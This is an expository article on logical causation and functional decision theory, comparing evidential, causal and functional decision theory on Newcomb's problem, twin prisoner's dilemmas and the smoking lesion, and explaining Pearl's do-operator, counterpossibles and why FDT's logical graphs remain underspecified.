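# Logical causation and interventions on the outputs of computations

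## Decisions, causal graphs and facts that could not be otherwise

Logical causation is the supposed dependence of events in the world on facts of logic or mathematics, especially on what a given computation outputs. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 when given 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but it is natural to say that both displays depend on the sum. The idea matters to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among her options, because of a theory that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). The theory, FDT, treats a choice as the output of the agent's decision function, a mathematical function that takes her beliefs and observations and returns an act. According to FDT, she should ask which output of that function would have the best results. But the function has only one output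 for her situation, so every other output she considers is one that it does not give and could not have given.

FDT enters a dispute between two older theories, which part company over a puzzle about boxes.

### Newcomb's problem and the copy

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who thought of it. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only B. A predictor that has been right in 99% of such cases has already forecast her choice. It put the million in B if it forecast that she would take only B, left B empty otherwise, and then went away.

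| | Predictor expected "only B" | Predictor expected "both" |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news. She evaluates each act by conditioning, which means adding the information that she has performed the act to her present beliefs and working out what she should then expect. If she learns that she took only B, B is 99% likely to be full, and she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she learns that she took both, B is only 1% likely to be full, and she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Under EDT, she should therefore take only B.

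Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act with the best effects. Nothing she does now will change whether the money is in the box. Let p be the probability that B is full. Taking only B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for any p, so CDT recommends it. The predictor can usually predict this choice, so a follower of CDT usually gets $1,000. Causal decision theorists know this and still defend taking both. They argue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrational people, and that someone who takes only B would still have done better by taking both.

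A second problem has no predictor. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each must cooperate or defect without communicating, and each knows that the other is identical. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

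EDT recommends cooperating, because if she cooperates then so does her copy, which is worth 2 to her, while if she defects then so does her copy, which is worth 1. A follower of CDT reasons that her act has no effect on her copy in the other room. If the copy cooperates with probability p, then cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so she defects. Her copy does the same, and each gets 1. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem with the copy's act in place of the prediction. The copy makes it easier to see than the predictor does that CDT's calculation gives weight to impossible outcomes, since the payoffs 3 and 0 can arise only if two identical deterministic agents in identical positions act differently.

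### Seeing the sprinkler on and turning it on

EDT gets the better payoff in both problems, but some people still hold CDT because EDT treats every correlation as a reason to act. Someone who visits the doctor is more likely to be seriously ill than someone who stays at home, and *Causation and Decision Theory* (Pearl, 2021) points out that a patient who chose by conditioning would stay away from the doctor to make serious illness less probable. She would also tamper with the barometer to prevent storms. A decision theory needs a way to separate what an act causes from what it merely indicates, and Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs provides the most explicit one.

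A causal graph is a diagram of variables and arrows. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents, and they determine its value, together with chance where needed. Pearl (2019) uses a now-standard example in *Probabilistic Reasoning*. The season affects whether it rains and whether a garden sprinkler is on, since people water in dry months. Rain and the sprinkler each make the pavement wet. The graph has four variables (season, rain, sprinkler and wet pavement) and one arrow for each of these four effects.

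Each variable has a structural equation, a rule that determines its value from the values of its parents. The rule for the pavement might be "wet if it rains or the sprinkler is on, and dry otherwise." The rule for the sprinkler returns "on" or "off" based on the season and some chance factor, such as whether the gardener remembers to turn it on. Each rule describes a separate mechanism, so someone can change one without changing the others.

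To illustrate how the graph is used, suppose the season is equally likely to be dry or wet. In the dry season, it rains on 10% of days and the sprinkler is on for 80% of days. In the wet season, it rains on 60% of days and the sprinkler is on for 20% of days. Within a season, rain and the sprinkler are independent. The overall chance of rain on a given day is then (0.10 + 0.60) / 2, or 35%.

Now suppose a passer-by sees that the sprinkler is on, which is evidence about the season. Four fifths of the days when the sprinkler is on fall in the dry season, so she should now think the season is dry with probability 0.8. Her probability for rain falls from 0.35 to 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20.

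Suppose instead that she walks over, without having looked, and turns the sprinkler on. She has learned nothing about the season, because the sprinkler is on through her doing and no longer responds to the time of year. Rain stays at 35%. Pearl writes this as do(Sprinkler = on) and gives an exact recipe for it. Delete the structural equation for the sprinkler, put "Sprinkler = on" in its place, leave every other equation as it was, and recompute. In the graph this amounts to cutting the arrow from season to sprinkler. In the mathematics it removes one factor from a product. Before the intervention, the probability of any full combination of values is

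P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler),

and after it the third factor is gone and "on" stands in the fourth:

P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | rain, on).

Intervening on the sprinkler can change only what lies downstream of it, here the pavement. The chance of a wet pavement also depends on whether the passer-by sees the sprinkler off or turns it off herself. It is 50% if she sees it off, because the season is then probably wet, and 35% if she turns it off.

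She could not have known from the probabilities alone which calculation to use. Pearl's example is fire and smoke. An arrow from fire to smoke and an arrow from smoke to fire can both reproduce the same correlations, yet putting out the fire stops the smoke, while clearing the smoke does not affect the fire. Whoever draws the graph must therefore learn which variable responds to which from something other than the correlations.

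EDT and CDT disagree about Newcomb's problem because EDT conditions on the act, while CDT applies the do-operator to it. In the causal graph that Yudkowsky and Soares draw for CDT, the agent's predisposition has an arrow to her act and another to the prediction, which determines what is in box B. Seeing her take only B raises the probability that B is full to 99%, because her act is evidence about her predisposition, just as seeing the sprinkler on lowers the probability of rain because it is evidence about the season. Setting her act cuts the arrow from her predisposition to the act, so it doesn't affect box B. FDT instead applies the do-operator to a variable for the output of her decision function, on which both the act and the prediction depend.

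### What a program outputs

This new variable is unusual because its value is a matter of mathematics, whereas whether the sprinkler is on depends on how the world happens to be. Given the program and its input, each step follows from the one before, so the output is as fixed as the value of 6288 + 1048. A machine running the program can still go wrong. If a cosmic ray strikes a circuit, the screen may show 7337, but that is a physical fact about the machine, and the sum is still 7336. A *logical fact* is a fact that logic or mathematics alone settles, such as the output of a fixed program on a fixed input. What a decision function selects in a given situation is also a logical fact. Kocurek points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) that mathematical facts are not contingent, so if a function does not select a certain act in a certain situation,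 it is impossible for it to do so.

People can still be unsure about such facts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an observer who knows which algorithm a computer is running but may be unsure of its output for either of two reasons. The input may have come from a coin toss she did not see, in which case she has to look at the coin, because thinking won't tell her how it landed. Or the algorithm may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which she could work out by thought alone but hasn't. The second kind of uncertainty is *logical uncertainty*, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Mathematicians had this uncertainty for more than a century and a half about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic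 mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof in November 2026, which ended the uncertainty but did not change whether the hypothesis was true.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then that statement follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues devised an algorithm that relaxes this requirement. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves those probabilities over time. For example, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular late digit is a 7. The algorithm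 is far too slow for practical use, as its inventors acknowledge, but it shows that degrees of belief about a program's output can be defined precisely.

Similarly, an agent who is still deliberating can be unsure what her own decision function will output. To choose, she also has to work out what would happen if it output "take both" and what would happen if it output "take only B," even though at least one of these suppositions is impossible.

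### Supposing something impossible

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be true if something were different. Yudkowsky's *Causal decision theories* illustrates this with two familiar sentences. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is surely right, since Kennedy was shot. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a counterfactual, and most people who think Oswald acted alone will reject it. The first sentence corresponds to conditioning and the second to intervention.

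A *counterpossible* is a counterfactual whose "if" part could not have been true. A *countermathematical* is a counterpossible whose "if" part denies a mathematical truth. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* (2021) includes the example "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have ended world hunger." Thomas Hobbes believed he had constructed, with ruler and compass, a square equal in area to a given circle, but no such construction is possible. The sentence still sounds false, because squaring the circle would not have fed anyone.

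The standard theories make it true that Hobbes would have ended world hunger if he had squared the circle. On David Lewis's 1973 account, a counterfactual is true if its "then" part holds in all the closest possible worlds where its "if" part holds, meaning those most like the actual world. Hobbes squares the circle in no possible world, so there is no counterexample in which he squares it and people still go hungry. The same reasoning makes it true that he would *not* have ended world hunger. Lewis accepted this result, and imagined someone responding to an impossible supposition with a shrug: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!"

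This is still the orthodox view. Its defenders include Williamson, whose *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* opens with two claims: if whales were fish, their behaviour would differ from what it is, and if whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it is. The claims sound incompatible, but if whales could not have been fish, the orthodox view counts both as true. Williamson attributes the apparent conflict to a rule of thumb. People treat "if A, then B" and "if A, then not B" as excluding each other, which is sound whenever A is possible, and they apply the same rule when A is impossible. Opponents of the orthodox view accept that such claims conflict, as they appear to. Many of them add impossible worlds to Lewis's picture, and must then explain which impossible worlds are closest to the actual one.

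The orthodox view, whatever its merits as a theory of English, is of no use to someone choosing by FDT. Suppose that an agent's decision function outputs "take only B." Then "if it had output 'take both,' I would have ended up with nothing" is true, and so is the same sentence with $1,000, $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 in place of "nothing." An option's expected value is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that it would follow, and those probabilities should sum to 1. Here each of the four outcomes has probability 1, so taking both boxes appears to be worth $2,002,000, which is more than the boxes can hold. An agent who trusted this figure would take both, contrary to the assumption about what her function outputs. If the assumption had been that it outputs "take both," the same arithmetic would have favoured taking only B.

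Being unsure of her own output does not solve her problem, because whatever probability she gives to *not* taking both boxes goes to all four outcomes at once. Declaring every counterpossible false does not help either, since every option she does not take would then be worth zero. Conditioning also fails once she is certain what her function outputs. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, so if B is impossible she has to divide by zero.

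Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, and Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, agree that FDT needs such an account to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares are somewhat encouraged that mathematicians reason fluently about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. This is some evidence that finding an account is not hopeless. However, an agent who can predict her own choice knows which of her suppositions is impossible, while a mathematician working on an open conjecture does not yet know this.

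With Pearl's method, one can answer "what if" questions without searching for the closest world. Given a graph, one sets a variable, cuts the arrows into it and recomputes. The variable might be whether a sprinkler is on, which anyone can change even in the wet season. But nobody can make a fixed program return something other than what it returns, so it is unclear whether "the output of my algorithm" can be a variable that one sets.

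## How functional decision theory sets the output of a decision function

FDT grew out of timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky (2010) proposed in *Timeless Decision Theory*. That paper extended causal graphs to represent computations and represented the decision-maker as one of them. Timeless decision theory recommends taking only box B in Newcomb's problem, and two of its followers cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. It still agrees with CDT in cases like the visit to the doctor, where an act is a symptom of some misfortune but not a cause of it.

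### Two calculators and a sum nobody has done

In the blog post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky argues for putting computations in the graph using the example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that are both about to compute 123 × 456. An observer knows each calculator's exact starting physical state but has not done the multiplication, so she is unsure what either screen will show.

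In a causal graph, a rule called d-separation is used to work out which variables are independent. If someone knows the values of all the ancestors of two variables, and has observed nothing downstream of both, learning one of the variables should not change her beliefs about the other. Rain and the sprinkler, for example, are correlated over the year but independent for someone who knows the season. The observer knows all the physical ancestors of both screens, so if the graph contains only physical variables, she should treat the screens as independent.

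Knowing the starting states does not make the screens independent for her. Suppose she has narrowed the product down to 56,088 or 56,098 and thinks each equally likely. If the screens were independent for her, she would give a probability of one half to their disagreeing. But she should think disagreement almost impossible, and if she reads 56,088 on Mars, she should expect 56,088 on Venus. Yudkowsky concluded that the graph needs another node for the unknown output of the computation, here the value of 123 × 456, with an arrow to each screen.

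This node behaves like an ordinary common cause even when calculators make mistakes. Suppose each calculator shows the right answer 90% of the time and the other candidate 10% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If three calculators show 56,088, 56,088 and 56,098, the odds are 9 to 1 that the product is 56,088, and the observer should expect a fourth calculator to show that number with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she then does the multiplication by hand and gets 56,088, the first three readings no longer affect her prediction, and her probability that the fourth will show 56,088 rises to 0.90.

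The extra node is needed because real observers have not worked out everything that follows from what they know. A reasoner who had done so would not need it, because the starting states settle what the screens will show. The argument supports the need for a node more strongly than it supports the direction of the arrows. As the fire and smoke example showed, different arrows can produce the same correlations, and the observer here has only a correlation. It is a natural but further assumption that the screens respond to the product and would have shown something else if the product had been different.

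An agent who is still deliberating does not yet know what her deliberation will output. If a predictor has run the same computation, she is like someone watching two calculators work on the same problem, except that she is one of the calculators. Timeless decision theory therefore has a node for the output of her computation, with arrows to her act and to the prediction, and she compares her options by setting that node. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains that she leaves the node's parents unchanged and recomputes its descendants.

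Other people had similar ideas at around the same time. Wei Dai's updateless theory, described in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), also has the agent choose the output of a program, but without a graph. For each output it might give, the agent's program uses what Dai called its "mathematical intuition" to assign probabilities to how other programs, which represent the world, might run. It then gives the output with the highest expected utility. The mathematical intuition replaces the graph's arrows in Yudkowsky's theory, but Dai did not specify how it works. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that even causal decision theorists should take only box B, once their causal model includes the state of mind that leads to the act. Yudkowsky and Soares list both men among FDT's forerunners.

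### From the physical act to the function's output

EDT, CDT and FDT all have the agent maximise expected utility. For each act available to her she constructs a *hypothetical*, a modified copy of her model of the world in which she performs that act, and works out how well she does there on average. The three theories differ over how she should construct it. An EDT agent conditions on the act. Yudkowsky and Soares write the CDT agent's rule, their equation (3), like this:

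CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

The symbols have these meanings:

- P is the agent's probability distribution over all the variables in her model.
- G is her causal graph of those variables.
- x is what she has observed, and OBS is the variable that records it.
- A is the finite set of acts open to her, a is one of those acts, and ACT is the variable for what she physically does.
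- V is the value of the outcome to her, which in these examples is an amount of money.
- E(V | …) is the average value of V, weighted by probability, under the conditions after the bar.
- "argmax" picks out the act for which that average is highest.

For each act available to her, the agent sets ACT to that act, cuts the arrows into ACT, takes account of what she has seen, and calculates her expected payoff. She then performs the act with the highest expected payoff.

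To turn this into FDT, the agent needs to suppose something about a logical fact instead of a physical one. Her model must first have variables for such facts. It might include one for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability on 7336, and it must include one for the output of her decision function. The most direct approach would then be an operator, which Yudkowsky and Soares call "true," that takes a logical sentence and revises P to describe a scenario in which the sentence holds. The rule would be

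FDT*(P, x) = argmax over a in A of E(V | true(FDT(P̲, x̲) = a))

where the underlined letters form part of a variable's name, in a way that matters again below. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it isn't clear how to define this operator.

An example is P(RIEMANN | true(¬TPC)), the agent's probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. The twin prime conjecture (TPC) holds that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do, and the sign ¬ means "not." Neither statement had been proved or disproved in 2017, so readers could easily take this as a question about evidence, namely how confident one should be in the Riemann hypothesis after learning that the twin prime conjecture is false.

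Of the Riemann hypothesis and the twin prime conjecture, only the second was still open as of September. Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the AI model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day after he released it, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the proof and the formal statement of what it proves, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof. In September, the statistician Weijie Su, who had used AI to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, told a Chinese newspaper that the twin prime conjecture itself was still a long way from being solved (韩, 2026, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*).

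Once the proof has made someone certain of the Riemann hypothesis, she remains certain of it when she conditions on anything she thinks possible. If the expression meant conditioning on evidence, its value would therefore now be 1. Under the "true" operator, its value could be lower if the Riemann hypothesis somehow depended on the twin prime conjecture. Similarly, someone who knows that the pavement is wet can think that it would have been dry if the sprinkler had been off.

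Yudkowsky and Soares avoid defining the operator by asking for more input. A CDT agent already starts with a causal graph, so they give the FDT agent a *logical graph*, a causal graph extended with variables for logical facts and with arrows for what depends on those facts. The extra arrows represent *subjunctive dependence*. In their terminology, two physical systems that compute the same function subjunctively depend on it, whether or not either system affects the other. With such a graph, the agent can use Pearl's do-operator again, and this gives FDT's rule, their equation (4):

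FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

Here G is the logical graph, and setting a logical variable in it is a *logical intervention*. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how to construct G. The other symbols mean what they meant for CDT. The FDT agent sets the output of her decision function instead of ACT. The observations x are part of the name of the variable she sets, whereas the CDT agent conditions on them. This second difference matters in problems where she sees something relevant before choosing.

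Yudkowsky and Soares regard hypotheticals as tools for evaluating acts, and compare them to notes on scratch paper. When an agent sets the output of her decision function, she changes a variable in her model and leaves the mathematical fact it represents unchanged. FDT therefore doesn't require her to alter mathematics, or to believe that her function could have returned something else. But she can't test her graph by intervening, as a gardener can by turning the sprinkler on and seeing what gets wet.

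### A variable named after the calculation that uses it

FDT has different meanings on the two sides of equation (4). On the left, FDT(P, G, x) is the act that the procedure returns. On the right, FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) is the name of a variable in the agent's model. Underlining a letter means that its actual value is written into the name, so if x is 3, Zx̲ is the name Z3. The agent is looking in her model for the variable that represents the output of the calculation she is carrying out.

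The agent can use a variable for her decision function's output without knowing its value, just as one can write "the 87,653rd digit of π" without having calculated it. Equation (4) doesn't require her to know what FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) is. She sets the variable to each act in turn, follows the arrows in the graph and compares the results. The calculation never has to run itself, so it doesn't loop forever.

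There is also a worry about size. The model contains a variable whose name spells out the model, so the model seems to contain a complete copy of itself, which contains another copy, and so on without end. The way out is that a description of the model can consist of instructions for building it. Here is an English sentence that works in this way:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

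Following the instruction produces the whole sentence, although the quoted part is only about half of it. Programmers call this trick quining. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, establishes that it is always available. For any program Q that accepts two inputs, there is a program e that, given any input y, returns whatever Q would return if given the text of e together with y. In effect, a program can always have access to its own text. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, the theorem shows how to construct a data structure that contains an accurate representation of itself, which is what equation (4) needs. The theorem does not determine which other variables should have arrows from this one.

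### Newcomb's problem with each graph

Yudkowsky and Soares work through Newcomb's problem with three imaginary agents: Eve, who follows EDT; Carl, who follows CDT; and Fiona, who follows FDT. None of them observes anything before choosing, so the observation x drops out of the equations.

Carl uses the CDT graph from before, with arrows from his predisposition to his act and to the prediction. The prediction also depends on whether the predictor gets this case right, which has a probability of 0.99. Fiona's graph is similar, but the variable for the output of her decision function replaces the predisposition.

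Fiona first sets that variable to "take only B." Following the arrows, she finds that her act is certain to be taking only B. The prediction is also "only B" with probability 0.99, in which case the box holds $1,000,000, and with probability 0.01 the predictor has made a mistake and the box is empty. The value of this option is

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

Next she sets the variable to "take both." Her act is now certain to be taking both. With probability 0.99 the predictor foresaw this and left B empty, so that she gets only the $1,000 in box A. With probability 0.01 the predictor was wrong and she gets $1,001,000. The value is

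0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $990 + $10,010 = $11,000.

So Fiona takes only box B.

Carl sets his act, which leaves box B as it was, so taking both comes out $1,000 ahead. Since Carl is able to follow this reasoning, he can tell that he will take both boxes and that the predictor has almost certainly foreseen it. If he is sure of this, his probability that B is full is 0.01, and his figures can stand beside Fiona's:

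| | Carl (sets his act) | Fiona (sets her function's output) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of taking only B | $10,000 | $990,000 |
| Value of taking both | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Carl and Fiona agree on the value of taking both boxes and disagree only on the value of taking just B, the option Carl rejects. When Carl imagines taking only B, he holds fixed the prediction that he would take both. An arrow does run from his predisposition to the prediction, so he would get Fiona's figures if he set his predisposition instead of his act. But he already had that predisposition when the predictor studied him, and CDT has him choose between acts he can perform now. Fiona sets the output of a function, which doesn't occur at any particular time, so she doesn't have to think of herself as changing the past.

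The same calculation works for the two identical agents in the prisoner's dilemma. In each agent's graph, one variable, the output of their shared function, has arrows to both acts. Setting it to "cooperate" gives each agent 2, and setting it to "defect" gives each agent 1. The payoffs 3 and 0 are impossible under either setting because they require the agents to act differently.

Eve's figures for Newcomb's problem are the same as Fiona's. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for Eve's first option, which should be $990,000.) But Eve gets them by conditioning, so if she were already certain that she would take both boxes, she could not evaluate the alternative, and she would take both. Fiona does not have this problem, because intervening on her function's output does not require dividing by that output's probability. Even if she were certain that she would take only B, she could still calculate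 $11,000 for taking both. So an agent with a logical graph can evaluate an option that she knows her function will not select, which neither conditioning nor the orthodox account of counterpossibles allows.

### Where EDT and FDT come apart

EDT, CDT and FDT recommend the same act when everything correlated with the agent's act, apart from her decision function, is an effect of that act. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is correlated with the act but is not an effect of it, and CDT recommends a different act from EDT and FDT. In the smoking lesion problem, which goes back to Brian Skyrms, EDT is the theory that differs from the other two.

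In this imaginary case smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion in an artery makes people love smoking, and 99% of those who have it also develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

If smoking were a sure sign of the lesion, and refraining a sure sign of its absence, Eve's calculation would give the same numbers as in Newcomb's problem. Smoking would be worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, and refraining would be worth $990,000. With a weaker but still substantial correlation, the gap is smaller, but she still refrains. For Carl and Fiona, the probability of cancer is the same whether they smoke or not, so smoking is worth $1,000 more, and they both smoke.

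Fiona treats the two problems differently because a predictor reasons about what she will do and a lesion does not. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a CDT agent like Carl. If someone offered Carl a binding commitment to take only box B before the predictor made its prediction, he would accept, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. He would turn down a binding commitment not to smoke, because it would not affect the lesion. So CDT itself distinguishes the two cases when the agent can commit early enough. A causal decision theorist can grant this and still maintain that once the predictor has left, it is too late for the choice to help.

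Fiona's graph has an arrow from her decision function to the prediction but none to the cancer. This structure comes from how Yudkowsky and Soares understand the two stories, and it is an input to equation (4).

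## What the formal definition leaves unspecified

Equation (4) contains no rule for building the logical graph, so two agents with the same beliefs and payoffs but different graphs can both follow it correctly and do opposite things.

Two problems can have the same probabilities and the same causal arrows and still need different logical graphs. Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem are an example. Following Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Yudkowsky and Soares turn Eve's model of Newcomb's problem into a model of the smoking lesion by renaming its variables. The predisposition becomes the lesion, the prediction becomes the cancer, and an empty box becomes death. Carl can reuse his model and its arrows in the same way. Fiona can't, because the arrow from her decision function to the prediction would become an arrow to the cancer.

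Yudkowsky and Soares say that when Fiona imagines a different act, she should imagine changes in "all and only those things that subjunctively depend" on her function's output. They set aside the question of how she should identify those things. Someone drawing her graph therefore has to work out which logical facts get variables, which arrows connect those variables to the rest of the graph, and how far a change in her function's output spreads to algorithms whose outputs tend to match its own but that never run it as a subroutine.

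### Which logical facts get variables

Equation (4) requires a variable for only one logical fact, the output of the agent's decision function on her present inputs. Even the smoking lesion problem needs more. The lesion affects an agent's tastes, which are among the inputs to her decision function, so Fiona with the lesion and Fiona without it carry out different calculations. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give her graph two function variables, one for an agent who likes smoking and one for an agent who slightly dislikes it. The lesion determines which of them controls her act. If she has the lesion with probability p, the smoking-lover's calculation controls her act with probability p, and setting its output to "smoke" is worth p × $1,000 more than setting it to "refrain," so she still smokes. Equation (4) does not supply the second variable, which Yudkowsky and Soares added after thinking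 about what the story implied.

Levinstein and Soares face a harder version of this problem in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. One in five people has a lesion that makes them more inclined to shoot but also makes their hands shake, so they always miss. Everyone else always hits. A miss is worth −30, a hit is worth 10 and not shooting is worth 0. A causal decision theorist can draw an arrow from the lesion to the act and calculate expected values. If a functional decision theorist replaces the act with her decision function, the arrow runs from the lesion to the output of a fixed function, which no lesion can change.

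Levinstein and Soares avoid this problem by adding variables for hard-wired algorithms that sometimes override FDT. In the version they work through, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 whenever FDT is in control, so FDT recommends shooting. They acknowledge that the correct answer can change if the details are filled in differently, and that the original story is "underspecified from the point of view of the functional decision theorist."

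*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) discusses a graph-based version of Dai's updateless theory. The agent sets the variable for her algorithm to each available policy in turn and adopts the policy with the best results. A policy is a plan that assigns an act to every possible observation. But a very accurate physical model of the world would have variables for molecules and none for algorithms. The modeller would have to coarsen it until a single variable stood for the agent's algorithm, and also separate the algorithm from the machinery that runs it. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general method for doing this or for recognising the same algorithm elsewhere in the world.

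### A predictor who looks only at eye colour

Levinstein and Soares describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye color. They argue that a blue-eyed follower of FDT will take both boxes, because the prediction does not depend on her decision function. They use the case to show that FDT does not recommend taking only box B just because a prediction is accurate.

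With a few more numbers, the case can match Newcomb's problem exactly. Say that half the population has blue eyes and the other half has brown eyes, and that 99% of brown-eyed people take only B. The predictor fills B for brown-eyed people and leaves it empty for blue-eyed people, so it is right 99% of the time. Fiona has never seen a mirror and does not know the colour of her eyes. Her options are worth the following:

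| | Graph with an arrow from her function to the prediction | Graph without that arrow |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only B | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| She takes both | $11,000 | $501,000 |

With the arrow, she gets the same figures as in Newcomb's problem and takes only B. Without it, B is 50% likely to be full whatever she sets her function to, so she takes both boxes.

Levinstein and Soares note that an agent can partly infer such dependencies from her conditional probabilities. Here, among people with the same eye colour, someone's choice carries no information about the prediction, so no arrow should run directly from the choice to the prediction. At least two graphs meet this condition. In one, eye colour influences both the choice and the prediction. In a second, the choice influences eye colour, which influences the prediction. These graphs imply the same independences, so no amount of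 data about eyes, choices and boxes would distinguish between them. If Fiona used the second, she would conclude that outputting "take only B" would make her eyes brown, and she would expect $990,000.

Nobody would accept that graph, but it is harder to find the principle in FDT that excludes it. The principle can't be that her eye colour came before her choice, because the prediction in Newcomb's problem also came before the choice. Nor can it be that she was born with her eye colour, because Levinstein and Soares draw an arrow from an agent's decision function to a trait they grant is inborn. In their example, the agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without psychopaths, but she would much rather live alongside them than die, and she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. They draw the arrow from her decision function to whether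 she is a psychopath because they take psychopathy to consist in dispositions to choose in certain ways. With this arrow, FDT recommends not pressing the button. They also mention a graph in which psychopathy influences her acts without passing through her reasoning. With that graph, pressing the button would not change her chance of being a psychopath, and she would press it if that chance was low enough.

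It is reasonable to distinguish between a disposition to choose and an eye colour, but the distinction comes from a view about what psychopathy is, which the equation does not provide.

A predictor's reliability does not settle whether its prediction depends on the agent's decision function. In the example that gave *Cheating Death in Damascus* its title, Death predicts which city a traveller will be in so that he can meet her there. In the 2017 conference version, Soares and Levinstein wrote that good predictors use the same decision procedure as the agent or a similar one. In the later version, Death may look the traveller up in an appointment book, and his location still depends on her function as long as he is reliable. But the predictor who looks at eyes is also reliable, in the sense of being right 99% of the time. One could distinguish the two by saying that Death would still have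 been right if her function had given a different output, whereas the other predictor would not. But that claim is a counterpossible, and the traveller was supposed to use the graph to work out which counterpossibles are true.

### Algorithms that match without calling each other

Soares and Fallenstein consider a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. They want a graph in which the opponent's act has two parents, the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. With the payoffs from the earlier dilemma, cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. The two options would be worth the same if the opponent matched her 75% of the time. If the graph has no arrow from her algorithm to the opponent's act, defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating,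 as it was for a follower of CDT.

Searching the world for exact copies of her algorithm would miss this opponent. But the opponent's instructions mention her algorithm, which gives a modeller a reason to draw the arrow. Suppose instead that a programmer who had never seen her code wrote the opponent, and that the two programs have made the same choice in 80% of their past games. The match is equally good, but it is unclear whether the opponent would have acted differently if her algorithm had given a different output. If it would have, she should cooperate. If the programs merely respond to similar features of the games in similar ways, perhaps she should defect. Soares and Fallenstein hold that a satisfactory theory must cover every algorithm that correlates with the agent's, including those of other agents who rely on an imperfect model of her, and they think this will be difficult in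 general.

Levinstein and Soares accept that FDT needs a notion of similarity between algorithms. If a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent, they want its output to vary with the agent's. They do not say how similar two algorithms must be, or how to get from their similarity to a probability that their outputs would change together. The simple choice, using the observed frequency of agreement, would make every correlation count as a dependence, including the one with eye colour, and FDT would inherit EDT's difficulties.

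They conclude that, without an account of reasoning about impossibilities or a reformulation that avoids the need for one, FDT "will remain underspecified in important respects." They also maintain that it is clear what depends on what in every problem they discuss. Yudkowsky and Soares are also relaxed about the difficulty, which they call technical rather than philosophical. They argue that an agent doesn't need a theory of all counterpossibles, because she only has to answer questions such as how a particular predictor would have responded to a different output. People have some ability to notice when others are predicting them and to take this into account.

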